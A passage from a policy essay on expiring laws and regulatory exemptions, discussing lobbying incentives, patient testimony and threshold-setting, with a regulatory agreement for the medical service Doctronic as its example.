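When a rule has an expiry date, every interested group knows when to lobby. The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiring tax breaks let politicians seek contributions from the same beneficiaries repeatedly. Gersen doubts that temporary laws increase lobbying overall. A group that gains $10 million a year from a rule would pay up to $100 million in total for ten years of it, ignoring interest, whether it pays once or every two years. But customers who stand to lose $8 each are even less likely to take part in five campaigns than in one.

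Exemptions also create defenders. Doctronic's other founder told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". Patients who rely on the service will want it to continue, and the company can bring them to a hearing. Their testimony would be useful evidence that the service is convenient, but it wouldn't measure rare errors.

Fixing a threshold in advance leaves less to argue about when the decision is due, though groups will lobby over the threshold instead. The Doctronic agreement lets the office's director amend the safety protocol in writing. The change to the second phase made the test stricter, but the director could use the same power to make it easier. Publishing the data and the reasons for each change would make it harder for the director to concede quietly, as would an independent evaluation several months before the deadline.

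Legislators can also lower the stakes by choosing what happens if they miss the deadline. If a mandate for full review would simply end, its opponents could get rid of it by blocking a vote. If the requirement would instead drop to a 10 percent sample, with full review returning after a set number of serious errors, neither side could get everything it wanted by delaying.
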